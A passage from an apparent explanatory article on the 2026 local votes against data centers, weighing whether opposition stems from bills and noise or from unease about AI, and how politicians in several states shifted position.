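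Lundry favors the simpler explanation, concluding that this was an election about affordability and that data centers were the part of it voters could see. The concrete complaints support this view, and so does the breadth of the opposition, since people in both parties pay electricity bills and dislike noise. Persily himself noted little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes. But in the Gallup poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be strongly opposed to data centers (56 percent versus 39 percent).

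Data centers were hardly a political issue in 2025, according to Reason. Their rapid rise as an issue fits either explanation, because AI has since become more capable and more prominent, and companies have also proposed more data centers in more towns.

An experiment could help separate the two. Researchers could give everyone the same description of a planned building's size, noise and demand for power and water, but tell some people that it would train AI models, others that it would store films and photographs, and others that it would be a factory. If 72 percent opposed the AI version, 65 percent the storage version and 60 percent the factory, most of the opposition would be to the nuisance, and 7 points would come from AI in particular. If all three versions got the same response, that would count against Mamo's explanation.

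Offers of compensation would also test whether people oppose data centers because of higher bills or because of AI. If a data center's developer guarantees that bills won't rise, people who mainly object to higher bills should drop their opposition, while people who object to AI should be less willing to accept the guarantee. Those who object to AI should also oppose data centers hundreds of miles away. A survey could then ask whether they would give up something, such as lower taxes, for AI rules that have no local benefit, like outside audits of AI companies.

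The ballot measures offer only limited evidence of voters' motives. Voters in Grove City and Janesville demanded the right to approve large projects, which suggests that some wanted control over development as well as quiet. Grove City's rule isn't specific to AI, since it covers any development that exceeds set limits on land (50 acres), power (20 megawatts) or daily water use (500,000 gallons). Harwood voters rejected a measure that offered more scrutiny without mentioning data centers.

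The nuisance of data centers alone could explain the local results, though wider unease probably made them more lopsided. But even if Mamo is entirely right, the votes would be a poor way to resist a gradual loss of control. Workers who lost out to robots often turned against trade and immigration, and politicians responded with tariffs and border controls. Voters uneasy about AI may similarly get restrictions on data centers. Developers could also satisfy many of them with cheaper electricity, which would not change who makes decisions in government.

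### What politicians have changed

Politicians changed position quickly once they noticed the opposition to data centers. In the spring, only 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). By August, candidates in both parties were hurrying to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted, as Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes.

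Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Shapiro signed an executive order in August. Shapiro won and Abbott lost, so a late change of position did not guarantee reelection. Mamo took their shifts as a sign of public pressure but acknowledged that he hadn't seen their internal polling.

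Many politicians responded by asking data centers to cover their own costs. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Haley Stevens supported building them if they paid for their own resources, and Husted in Ohio wanted them to offset their electricity use. Others wanted to stop construction, and support for a moratorium became a litmus test for some progressive voters, according to McDowell News' *Data center issue splits Dems ahead of midterms*. Mamo, who advises Democrats, opposes a national ban because some places want the investment.

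The clearest changes so far are local. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide data center moratorium, but in November three local measures there imposed six-month pauses. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, will hold three more votes between them in December. The new Congress cannot pass anything until it meets in January 2027.

Culpepper's argument about quiet politics suggests that the industry will find it harder to get what it wants on data centers now that voters are paying attention. It may do better on rules for testing AI models or for using them in government, which few voters follow. A town that bans data centers avoids their noise and water use, but its benefits office can still send every claim to an AI model running in another state.
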